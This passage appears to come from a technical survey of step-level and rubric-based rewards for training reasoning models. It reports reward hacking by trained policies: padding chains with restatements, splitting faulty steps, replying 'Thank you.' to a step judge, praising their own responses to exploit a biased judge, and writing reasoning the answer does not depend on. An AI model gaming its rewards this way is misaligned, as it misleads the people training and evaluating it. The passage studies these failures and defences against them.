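|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| b | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both chains end with the correct answer, 4, so a binary reward would give both of them 1. StepCodeReasoner gives up to 1 point for the intermediate values and 1 for the final answer, so the first chain earns 2 and the second earns 1.33. The second chain's value for *b* scores 0 even though it follows correctly from the wrong *a*, because the check tests whether each value is true, not whether the step is valid.

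An unsound chain can still receive most of the reward. In one of the paper's examples, the model mispredicted three of six printed values, including the value the function returned, but then gave the right answer and received 1.48 out of 2. The training algorithm offsets this by comparing rollouts at each print statement separately, so a wrong value can get a negative advantage even in a successful chain. A correct value also gets a bonus, which is larger if the values after it are correct too.

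| Training | Correct final answers | Correct intermediate values |
|---|---|---|
| CodeReasoner-7B, an earlier model trained on final results | 85.6% | 63.5% |
| StepCodeReasoner's own pipeline, final results only | 84.5% | 66.3% |
| StepCodeReasoner | 91.6% | 80.7% |

The middle row is the fairer comparison, since both versions of the new model had practised writing traces. It also gives a rough estimate of how much wrong reasoning accompanies right answers. In that row, 33.7% of values were wrong. If every program has the same number of printed values, programs with wrong final answers account for at most 15.5 of those percentage points, so at least 18% of all values were wrong in programs that the model answered correctly. The same calculation for StepCodeReasoner gives at least 11%.

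The gain in accuracy depends on writing out the trace. Without print statements at test time, StepCodeReasoner averaged 84.8% on the CRUXEval benchmark, slightly below CodeReasoner's 86.0%. With them, it averaged 91.1%, and on the benchmark's output-prediction questions it used about 470 tokens per answer instead of 310.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace running the code, but GPT-4o judged the intermediate values correctly only 73% of the time. The interpreter, however, checks only the printed values, so a false explanation passes if the right number follows it. The method covers only Python and puts no print statements inside loops, because the trace would be too long for the model to handle.

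### When every step is formal

In a formal proof, a program checks every step. A proof in the proof assistant Lean is a series of commands called tactics, each of which reduces the current goal to simpler ones. Lean accepts the proof only if every tactic is valid and no goal remains. In the theorem about GRPO, β is the chance that unsound reasoning earns the reward, and here it is zero. A binary reward for passing Lean's check therefore already rewards only sound reasoning.

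This guarantee covers the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Suppose someone wants a theorem about the real numbers whose square is 2 but declares *x* to be a whole number. No whole number has a square of 2, so the assumptions contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean will accept a proof that *x* is 5. In theorem proving, the statement is usually fixed and the model only searches for a proof, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains. A policy that wrote its own statements could learn to write ones that are easy to prove.

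Lean can also reject sound proofs because training runs limit the time for each check. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, found that a limit of 5 seconds cut off even fairly simple proofs and gave the worst results. A limit of 15 seconds gave the best balance and sometimes gave better results than 30 seconds, perhaps because it favoured short proofs.

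Lean's error messages show which tactic failed, while a single verdict on the whole proof does not. Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a successful proof a score of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error scored −0.05, and the rest scored −0.1. They subtracted the group's success rate from each score and added the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage at the tactic's first token. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, this adds 0.75 for a tactic in a successful proof, −0.30 for a tactic before the first error in a failed proof, and −0.35 for the failed proof's remaining tactics.

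Valid tactics in failed proofs receive a small penalty because Lean certifies a tactic as valid even if it contributes nothing to the proof. If these tactics earned a positive reward, a policy could pad its failed proofs with valid but useless steps.

Before this training, the model solved 56.7% of the problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, with 64 attempts per problem. Training on whole proofs raised this to 57.9%, step scores alone gave 56.8%, and the two together gave 59.2%. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the combination made no difference at 64 attempts. When the verifier already rejects every unsound proof, step scores can only help the model learn faster.

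### Formal claims inside ordinary reasoning

Most users want an explanation they can read, and attaching a formal proof does not ensure that the explanation is sound. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, began by having a 7-billion-parameter model write its reasoning and then a Lean proof. Few of the proofs compiled, and those that did often used a single all-purpose tactic that had little to do with the written reasoning.

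Their alternative, PRoSFI, requires less of the model. After each step in ordinary language, the model writes a short record with the conclusion in logical notation, the rule it applied and the earlier statements it used. For example, it might use "every poet reads" and "Ana is a poet" to conclude that Ana reads. An automated prover then checks whether each conclusion follows from the statements listed in its record. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails, 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is right, and 0 otherwise.

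On a hard set of logic puzzles, the model answered 93.0% correctly when trained with PRoSFI and 91.3% when trained with an answer reward. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, found both a correct answer and valid reasoning in 76.1% of responses with PRoSFI, compared with 22.0% with the answer reward. The only possible answers were true and false, so unsound reasoning often earned the answer reward. The answer-trained model wrote free-form explanations, so some of the difference may come from the format. The chess results suggest that the format alone would not have been enough, since models that had learned a clear format stopped using much of it when only their moves were rewarded.

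A chain that passes every check can still be unsound, because the formal records may leave out part of the written argument. These puzzles also came with their premises already in formal notation. Someone has to translate a problem stated only in ordinary language before a program can check it.

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard this translation is. Lean accepted 58.0% of the formal versions at first and 99.6% after the model used the error messages to make repairs. The share of successful proofs rose from 42.3% to 76.4%. A translation that Lean accepts can still differ in meaning from the original.

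VeriLogic's model tries to prove a statement and its opposite, and separately argues that the answer is unknown. A prover can check the first two arguments, but the third contains no proof to check, and failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. Applying the proof rewards to the matching parts of the response raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy only from 92.7% to 93.7%. Random rewards had already produced 91.9%, so the accuracy figures provide little evidence about whether the proof checks help. Giving the model formal versions of the problems had a much larger effect, raising accuracy from 80.7% to 90.0% before any reinforcement learning.

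### Correct claims that do not solve the problem

A chain of reasoning can pass all its checks without reaching the correct answer. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, rewarded a model for finding the right evidence on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Human annotators had marked the relevant facts, so irrelevant ones could not earn the reward. But the model still had to learn to combine the facts. Rewarding evidence alone raised the share of correct answers only from 46.8% to 47.3%, while rewarding answers alone raised it to 57.7%.

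In some domains, such as content moderation, many claims can't be checked adequately. For problems with pictures, Xu and colleagues wrote a program that checks which part of an image the model cropped and whether the model's answer matches the text of its claim. The program can't check whether the model understood what it saw. The picture benchmark was the only one of their five on which a language-model judge produced a better policy than the program did, by 35.2% to 34.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

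## Combining reasoning scores with the answer reward

When no program can check a claim, a learned judge has to score the reasoning, and every learned judge makes mistakes. Training makes the policy produce more reasoning chains like the ones the judge mistakenly scored well, so developers rarely train on a reasoning score alone.

*VeriGate* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics without any answer check. Its reward was the product of the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the better PRMs of its size. The model solved 31% of GSM8K's word problems, compared with 71% when trained with ordinary GRPO. In a separate test, where fewer than 2% of its answers were right, its chains averaged 0.51 under the PRM used in training but only 0.03 under a different PRM. The wrong chains that scored well tended to be long, with many steps. However, a 7-billion-parameter model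 trained on the same kind of reward scored 92.0%, compared with 92.3% with GRPO, so a collapse is not inevitable in a short run.

### Adding and multiplying

Most designs keep the answer check and combine it with the reasoning score. Let *a* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *q* be the reasoning score, from 0 to 1. The two simplest rules are

$$R_{\text{add}} = (1-w)\,a + w\,q, \qquad R_{\text{mult}} = a\,q$$

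where *w* is the weight on the reasoning. The table applies both rules to four chains, with *w* = 0.5. The last two columns show the advantages if the four chains formed one GRPO group.

| Answer | Reasoning | Added | Multiplied | Advantage, added | Advantage, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.45 | +1.70 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.23 | −0.24 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.73 |
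| 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | −1.30 | −0.73 |

Adding the reasoning score to the answer reward gives partial credit for good reasoning that reaches a wrong answer. This can separate the two wrong answers, and it provides a signal even when every answer in the group is wrong. But it also rewards convincing text that doesn't help reach the answer, and the lucky chain in the second row still gets a positive advantage. If *w* is above 0.625, the wrong answer in the third row gets a higher reward than the correct one in the second. Meta's four-part reward for content moderation is a sum of this kind.

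Multiplication gives a wrong answer no reward, however good the reasoning looks. In this group it also pushes the lucky chain below average. R-Align requires both the label and the rationale to be right, which is the same rule with *q* limited to 0 or 1. However, all wrong answers get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from a group without a correct answer. The judge's errors also affect the reward more under multiplication. If the judge wrongly gives a sound chain 0.2, the chain loses 0.8 of its reward under multiplication and 0.4 under addition.

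Some additive designs try to correct the judge's scores using the true outcome. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which trains agents to analyse data, adds the average step score to the outcome reward. If the PRM's score for the last step disagrees with the true outcome, the outcome replaces that score. This protects little in a long chain because it changes only one score in the average. With ten steps and *w* = 0.5, the replacement can move the total by at most 0.05.

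### Padding and the weakest step

A PRM produces many scores per chain, and the way developers combine them can create its own exploit. Suppose a chain has three steps, which score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The policy then adds five harmless restatements of the problem, each of which scores 0.9.

| Rule | Original chain | With five restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.81 |
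| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The restatements more than triple the sum without fixing the bad step. They raise the average by less, leave the minimum unchanged, and lower the product.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum for much of the trouble with PRMs in training. In reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is usually the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. If *r<sub>t</sub>* is the score of step *t* and *m* is the position of the worst step, the credit for step *t* is

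$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le m \\ 0 & \text{if } t > m \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one shares its score, and later steps get nothing. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores, then sums the results as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With *T* = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the total for the three-step chain is 0.201. The five restatements raise it only to 0.204.

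In one of the paper's training examples, a response opened with three steps of general planning, which the PRM scored highly, followed by six steps of working that contained mistakes. Summation gave the planning steps positive credit and the working negative credit, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Taking the minimum instead gave every step negative credit, as an answer check would for a wrong solution.

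On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, even when some problems also had an answer reward. By step 80, the average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. Training with the minimum score instead of the sum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives the averages for three starting models. In the last row, a tenth of the 8,000 training problems had an answer reward.

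| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| PRM only, minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| PRM, plus answers for 10% of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Combining the two rewards gave the best results on all three models, and the runs with a PRM needed only about 30% as many training steps as those with only the answer reward to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. The highest average, 53.3, overstates the benefit because it depends heavily on AMC23, a small competition set where the combination scored 82.5% and the other two rewards 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, that model averaged between 45.3 and 46.0 with all three rewards. The scores also come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show whether performance later collapsed.

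The PRM-only runs did collapse later. Around step 270, the PRM's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it treats a polite remark as an acceptable opening. Taking the minimum step score doesn't prevent this, because a chain with no real steps has no bad step. Cheng and colleagues saw this collapse in every run that relied on the PRM alone, and adding the answer reward for a tenth of the problems prevented it.

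Training also failed in two other ways. One version compared each response with the average score per step in its group, which penalised responses with more steps. The model then put its whole solution into a single step, leaving the PRM nothing to compare. In another run, with the process rewards doubled, long and repetitive responses began to reach correct answers at training step 361. The answer check rewarded them, and training collapsed by step 365. When the researchers gave such responses a reward of 0, the model began repeating itself in ways their detector missed.

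### Using the judge to choose training examples

A PRM can influence training without contributing to the reward. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to choose which rollouts to train on. Its method, PROF, samples more rollouts than it needs and groups them by whether the final answer is correct. It then ranks each group by average step score, penalizing chains with only one step or too many.

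Suppose 10 of 16 rollouts are correct and the update uses eight. PROF keeps the four correct rollouts with the highest step scores and four incorrect ones. One version picks the incorrect rollouts at random, while the other keeps those with the weakest reasoning. GRPO then trains on the eight with the answer reward alone. A high PRM score therefore cannot give a wrong answer a positive reward, although a style that the PRM scores highly can still become more common among correct answers.

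The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. "Blend" adds the average step score, with a weight of 0.8, to the answer reward.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.2 | 49.9 | 23.6 |
| Blend | 35.3 | 47.3 | 15.7 |
| PROF, incorrect rollouts at random | 40.2 | 50.6 | 25.4 |
| PROF, both groups ranked | 39.6 | 51.7 | 22.7 |

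Blending did worse than ignoring the PRM on all three models. The blended policy's responses grew steadily longer and more repetitive, as the padding example predicts for an average. Using a weaker PRM lowered PROF's score on the 7B model by only about a point. PROF needs more computation to generate and score the extra rollouts, but it still beat GRPO by almost 2 points when both used the same amount of computation.

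The effect on the reasoning itself was smaller. A judge model found flaws in 26% of the correct solutions that the untrained 7B model produced. Discarding the half with the lowest PRM scores removed 66% of the flawed solutions, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half at random. This lowered the flawed share only from 26% to about 18%. After training, the judge found flaws in 8% of correct test solutions from GRPO and 6% from PROF. Ye and colleagues also report that continuations from PROF's steps reached the correct answer more often, but invalid steps can also lead to correct answers.

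### Credit for the sound part of a failure

When an attempt fails, its first few steps may still be good. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 failed rollouts and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. They use the PRM only to find the first error, the task that benchmarks such as ProcessBench test. They treat the first step that scores below 0.8 as that error.

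Every token in a correct rollout earns 1. In a failed rollout, the tokens before the first error earn 0.5 and the rest earn 0. The method averages these rewards within each rollout, averages the results over the group, and subtracts that group average from each token's reward to get its advantage. Suppose one of four rollouts succeeds and the other three make their first error halfway through. The rollout averages are 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, and the group average is 0.44. Tokens in the successful rollout get an advantage of +0.56. In the failed rollouts, tokens before the error get +0.06 and the rest get −0.44. If all four rollouts fail halfway through, tokens before the error get +0.25 and the rest get −0.25, whereas GRPO with a binary reward would give every token an advantage of 0.

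The first version led to a new exploit. The model numbered its own steps, so it could split one large faulty step into many small ones, most of them correct, and earn the reward on more of its text. Liu and colleagues then withheld the reward from the end of the good opening, a stretch as long as the question, so that small steps added just before the error earn nothing. The change greatly reduced the number of steps, although the researchers accept that the cut-off is a rule of thumb.

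With the fix, the method averaged 35.4% on eight benchmarks with Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 33.7% for GRPO and 31.8% for a weighted sum of PRM and answer rewards. With Qwen3-8B-Base the three averages, in the same order, were 38.0%, 36.6% and 35.2%, and with an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B they were 44.8%, 42.9% and 39.8%. The PRM lengthened each training step by only about 10%.

The difference in the number of attempts weakens the evidence that good openings lead to solutions. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed 32 times from scratch but succeeded at least once when it continued from one of its own good openings. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 continuations from each opening, however, so a problem could receive as many as 1,024 further attempts, and some of the successes may come from the extra attempts.

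VeriGate restricts the PRM further, to groups in which every answer is wrong. This is a common case. Before training, the 1.5B model failed on every attempt for 46% of problems in the MATH dataset, and after one pass of GRPO the figure was still 40%. In such a group, each step gets the sum of its own score and all later scores, and the method normalises these sums across the group:

$$c_j = r_j + r_{j+1} + \dots + r_S, \qquad A_j = \frac{c_j - \bar{c}}{\mathrm{std}(c)}$$

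If at least one rollout is correct, training uses ordinary GRPO. The table shows the 1.5B model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8 |
| PRM product only | 10.0 |
| PRM product, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step rewards on every group | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups accounts for most of the improvement, since even the product reward, which had failed badly before, beats GRPO under this rule. *VeriGate* reports gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7B model, but these are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. The average score rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively.

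The normalisation cancels any change that raises or rescales the sums equally for every step in a group, but not the effect of padding a single chain. Adding the five restatements to the end of the three-step chain above would raise the first step's sum from 2.0 to 6.5, which would increase its advantage relative to steps in shorter chains. The switch to ordinary GRPO limits the effect of padding, because the PRM has no influence once the policy starts to solve a problem.

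Neither of these methods does anything about lucky answers, which still earn full reward.

### Tolerating flawed successes early

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address lucky answers directly in *FAPO*. They found flaws in 20% to 40% of the correct rollouts from three existing models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. During ordinary training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the flawed share of correct rollouts stayed at about 30% while accuracy rose. This is less encouraging than the 8% Ye and colleagues found after GRPO, but the two teams used different judges and problems.

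In a first experiment, Ding and colleagues treated flawed successes as failures. The model eventually did better than with the answer reward but improved more slowly at first. They concluded that a flawed success is a useful stepping stone for a model that can't yet produce a sound one. FAPO's reward is therefore

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{correct answer, sound chain} \\ 1-\lambda & \text{correct answer, flawed chain} \\ -1 & \text{wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

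With the default λ = 1, a flawed success earns 0. Because GRPO subtracts the group average, this same reward can encourage a flawed chain early in training and discourage it later. The earlier group of eight attempts at 16/64 had two sound successes, one digit-canceller and five wrong answers. The average reward is (2 − 5)/8 = −0.375, so the digit-canceller gets an advantage of +0.44, compared with +1.29 under the binary reward. If the policy improves until five attempts are sound, one cancels digits and two are wrong, the average rises to +0.375 and the digit-canceller gets −0.44. The advantage turns negative automatically once sound successes outnumber wrong answers.

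A 4-billion-parameter judge finds the flaws. It learned from a larger model's labels. Its reward fell as the error it chose got further from the labelled one, so it couldn't earn full reward just by guessing that a chain was flawed. The table compares FAPO with the answer reward on Qwen2.5-32B. GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, answer reward | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, answer reward | Flawed share, FAPO |
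|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

The model that measured the share of flawed answers had also labelled the judge's training data, so its measurements may be biased towards FAPO. Human reviewers found flaws in 15 of 60 correct answers from the baseline and 9 of 60 from FAPO. This difference also favours FAPO but could be due to chance. Multiple-choice questions remained the hardest case, as expected given how easy they are to guess, with flaws in 7 of FAPO's 20 correct answers.

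A test of different values of λ suggests that the default is too lenient. The 7B model scored 32.1 when correct answers with flawed reasoning earned full reward, 34.6 when they earned 1/3, 36.8 when they earned 0, and 39.6 when they earned −1/3. With a harsher penalty, flawed chains still get some tolerance early on, but they lose it sooner.

Ding and colleagues also tried rewarding the proportion of steps that came before the first error. The policy began to leave out any step it was unsure of, which made its arguments harder to follow, and it stopped improving. The policy in *Save the Good Prefix* had instead added steps to gain reward. FAPO checks only whether a correct solution contains a flaw, which gives the policy less to manipulate, although skipping a doubtful step could still help if the judge misses the gap. The judge increased training time by less than 20%.

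### Judges that work from a rubric

The clearest measurements of how policies exploit judges come from open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where no answer check limits the damage. In these tasks, a judge model decides which of a rubric's criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The judge grades a whole response rather than a chain of reasoning that leads to a checkable answer, but its weaknesses are relevant to rubrics for reasoning too.

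In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit and counted how many of these credits a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

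With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science. Both judges wrongly accepted the same kinds of responses: those that met only part of a criterion, only implied what it required, or covered the right topic without making the specific claim.

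A more accurate judge solved only part of the problem. On medical questions, three models judging with the rubric preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model for 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. The policy learned to write long answers full of relevant-sounding claims. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this rubric exploitation, because the policy meets the criteria while defeating their purpose.

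A policy can raise its reward by praising its own responses, as well as by padding them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see when a policy learned to exploit them. A response with the favoured feature earned an extra 0.5. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the unmodified judge. After training with a judge that favoured self-praise, it scored 36.1.

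The policy found the planted bias in six of eight runs, after 68 to 478 training steps. It tended to find a bias sooner if the favoured feature was already more common in good responses, since training on the real task then made the feature more common. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests that the most dangerous biases may be those that favour features that look like signs of quality, such as a confident tone or a tidy structure.

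One defence is to keep changing the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, and removes the same ones for every response in a group so that the scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns reward less reliably. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. One version of the method therefore removes similar criteria together.

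Without the defence of dropping half the criteria, the training judge's score for Qwen3-8B on a hard set of medical questions rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over the last 200 of 600 steps from 28.2 to 30.1 on medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science. The science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, so the method slows the exploitation but doesn't stop it.

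Peak scores were nearly the same with and without dropout, so stopping training at the right moment would have worked about as well. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They give the policy the rubric and have it write answers, then compare the probability of those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

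*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts. Dropping criteria at random can't fix a rubric that has no penalty for false or irrelevant claims, because no subset of it has one either.

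## Written reasoning that the answer does not depend on

Rubrics, step judges and programmed checks all score the text of a chain, but they don't test whether the model used that text to reach its answer. A model may be able to answer that 16/64 is 1/4 without writing any steps. If it writes out a correct division of the numerator and denominator by 16 anyway, the chain is sound, but the answer would have been the same without it. Another model may cancel the sixes and rely on that unsound step for its answer. Soundness is the main concern for someone checking the argument, but someone reading the chain to learn how the model reached its answer also needs to know whether the answer depended on it.

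### Cutting the chain short

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test whether a model's answer depends on its written chain of reasoning by cutting the chain short. They keep only the first *k* tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability *p<sub>k</sub>* of the answer it gave after the full chain. They repeat this for every *k* up to the chain's full length, *T*. If the probability is as high at the start as at the end, the answer did not depend on the chain.

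They compare *p<sub>k</sub>* with *p<sub>T</sub>* using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has two outcomes, the model's answer and anything else. Let *H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1−*p*) log(1−*p*) be the uncertainty about an event with probability *p*. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T) = H\!\left(\frac{p_k+p_T}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_k)+H(p_T)}{2}$$

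and the causal importance of the reasoning is its average over all the cuts:

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

The score ranges from 0 to 1 when the logarithms are base 2. The table compares two invented chains, each cut at only four points to keep the sum short.

| Share of chain kept | First chain: probability of its answer | Divergence | Second chain: probability of its answer | Divergence |
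|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.41 | | 0.002 |

The first model computed its answer in the second half of the chain, while the second model's answer was almost fixed within the first quarter.

The average also depends on where the decisive step comes. If the first model had reached its answer a fifth of the way through the chain and spent the rest checking it, its score would be only 0.14, even though its answer would depend on the chain just as much.

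### Leaving out the question

A chain can determine the answer and still be too vague for anyone else to follow. Yu and colleagues therefore use a second measure, the sufficiency of the reasoning. They delete the answer wherever it appears word for word in the chain, then ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow what remains and state the answer it leads to. They do this once with the question and once without it. If *q* is the question, *t′* the chain without its answer and *ŷ* the other model's reply, then

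$$\mathrm{SR} = 1 \ \text{ when } \ \hat{y}(t') = \hat{y}(q, t'), \qquad \mathrm{SR} = 0 \ \text{ when the two replies differ}$$

A chain scores 1 if the question adds nothing to it. Using GPT-4.1-mini instead gave almost the same results.

This test is lenient, so a low score is more informative than a high one. Yu and colleagues point out that a chain can pass without containing every necessary step. An unsound chain can also pass. For example, a chain that says to take 16/64 and cross out both sixes leads a reader to 1/4 with or without the question, so it scores 1. The formula also compares the two replies only with each other, so two replies of "no answer found" would count as agreement unless the researchers excluded them.

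### Forty puzzles

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO and an outcome reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated problems such as small sudokus, matrix rotations and geometry questions. During training, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18, while sufficiency fell on 17. Where the model's reasoning chains were clear and useful at the start, they tended to remain so.

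On a task that applies a series of operations to a matrix, accuracy improved while the reasoning chains shrank to outline plans without any intermediate matrices. On a geometry task, the chains instead came to include slopes, line equations and the final calculation. The most extreme case was a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle. By the end of training, its entire chain was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text in its instructions. The explanations from Meta's moderation models similarly shrank to little more than a verdict.

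To test whether the chains helped, the researchers trained another copy of the model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this copy was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the model that wrote chains. On the remaining tasks, the model that wrote chains was 18 points more accurate.

The earlier theorem about GRPO helps explain this. If the answer to a question does not depend on the chain, sound and unsound chains are equally likely to end in a correct answer, so both have an expected advantage of zero. The reward can still improve the answers, but it does not train the model to write one chain rather than another.

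Causal importance and sufficiency both reliably increased only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On the other tasks, sufficiency fell 63% of the time. But both measures also rose after a slightly smaller gain, when the researchers trained the model on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset. Accuracy there rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues suggest that the measures improve when a model has to reason better to succeed. That would also explain why Wen and colleagues saw reasoning chains improve during mathematics training.

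Models with 1.5 billion parameters ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. With 7 billion, causal importance was still near zero on some tasks, but sufficiency generally rose. All of these models are small, and their reasoning was limited to 1,024 tokens during training. The experiment shows that answer rewards can leave a model's written reasoning unused, but not how often this happens in the much larger models that companies deploy.

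### Making the answer depend on the chain

Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to write worked solutions for eight of the tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They trained the 3B model to imitate the reasoning in some of these solutions, without the final answers, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The table gives approximate scores at the end of reinforcement learning.

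| Worked solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without worked solutions but reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them. Reasoning could help with these puzzles after all, but without worked solutions the model had not learned a useful way of reasoning, so training improved its direct guesses instead. A low score for causal importance therefore doesn't prove that a task needs no reasoning.

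The researchers also tried to raise the two measures without worked solutions, by adding one of them to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + w\,\mathrm{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = R_{\text{outcome}} + w\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

A weight of 1 worked best. To save computation, they measured causal importance at ten points in the chain instead of at every token. Rewarding either measure generally also raised the other, and final accuracy was about the same as with the outcome reward alone. In repeated runs with the causal-importance reward, accuracy rose more slowly at first. Neither reward reliably helped on tasks where the model initially got almost no answers right, because neither contains information about how to solve the task.

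A policy could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its chain, since the other model would then always see the question. The researchers checked for this by also deleting any paraphrase of the question from the chain, and sufficiency still improved. The causal importance score has a different weakness. It averages over tokens, so as a reward it favours delaying the answer over checking it. The chain that finds its answer in the first fifth and then checks it scores 0.14, while a chain of the same length that fills the first four fifths with preamble and then solves the problem scores 0.57.

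The bonus is added to the outcome reward, so when its weight is 1, a wrong answer with a sufficient chain earns as much as a correct answer with an insufficient one. A chain that cancels digits can score well on both measures, so neither bonus can replace a check of whether the reasoning is valid.

### Confidence that rises too early

A model that takes a shortcut may settle on its answer early and then write a chain to justify it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, use this early commitment to detect individual chains that hide a shortcut. In mathematics, they created shortcuts by telling the model that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer, training it on problems whose index number was the answer, or training it with a faulty verifier that also accepted any multiple of 5. They classed a chain as a shortcut if its answer passed with the hint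 or fault in place but failed once they removed it.

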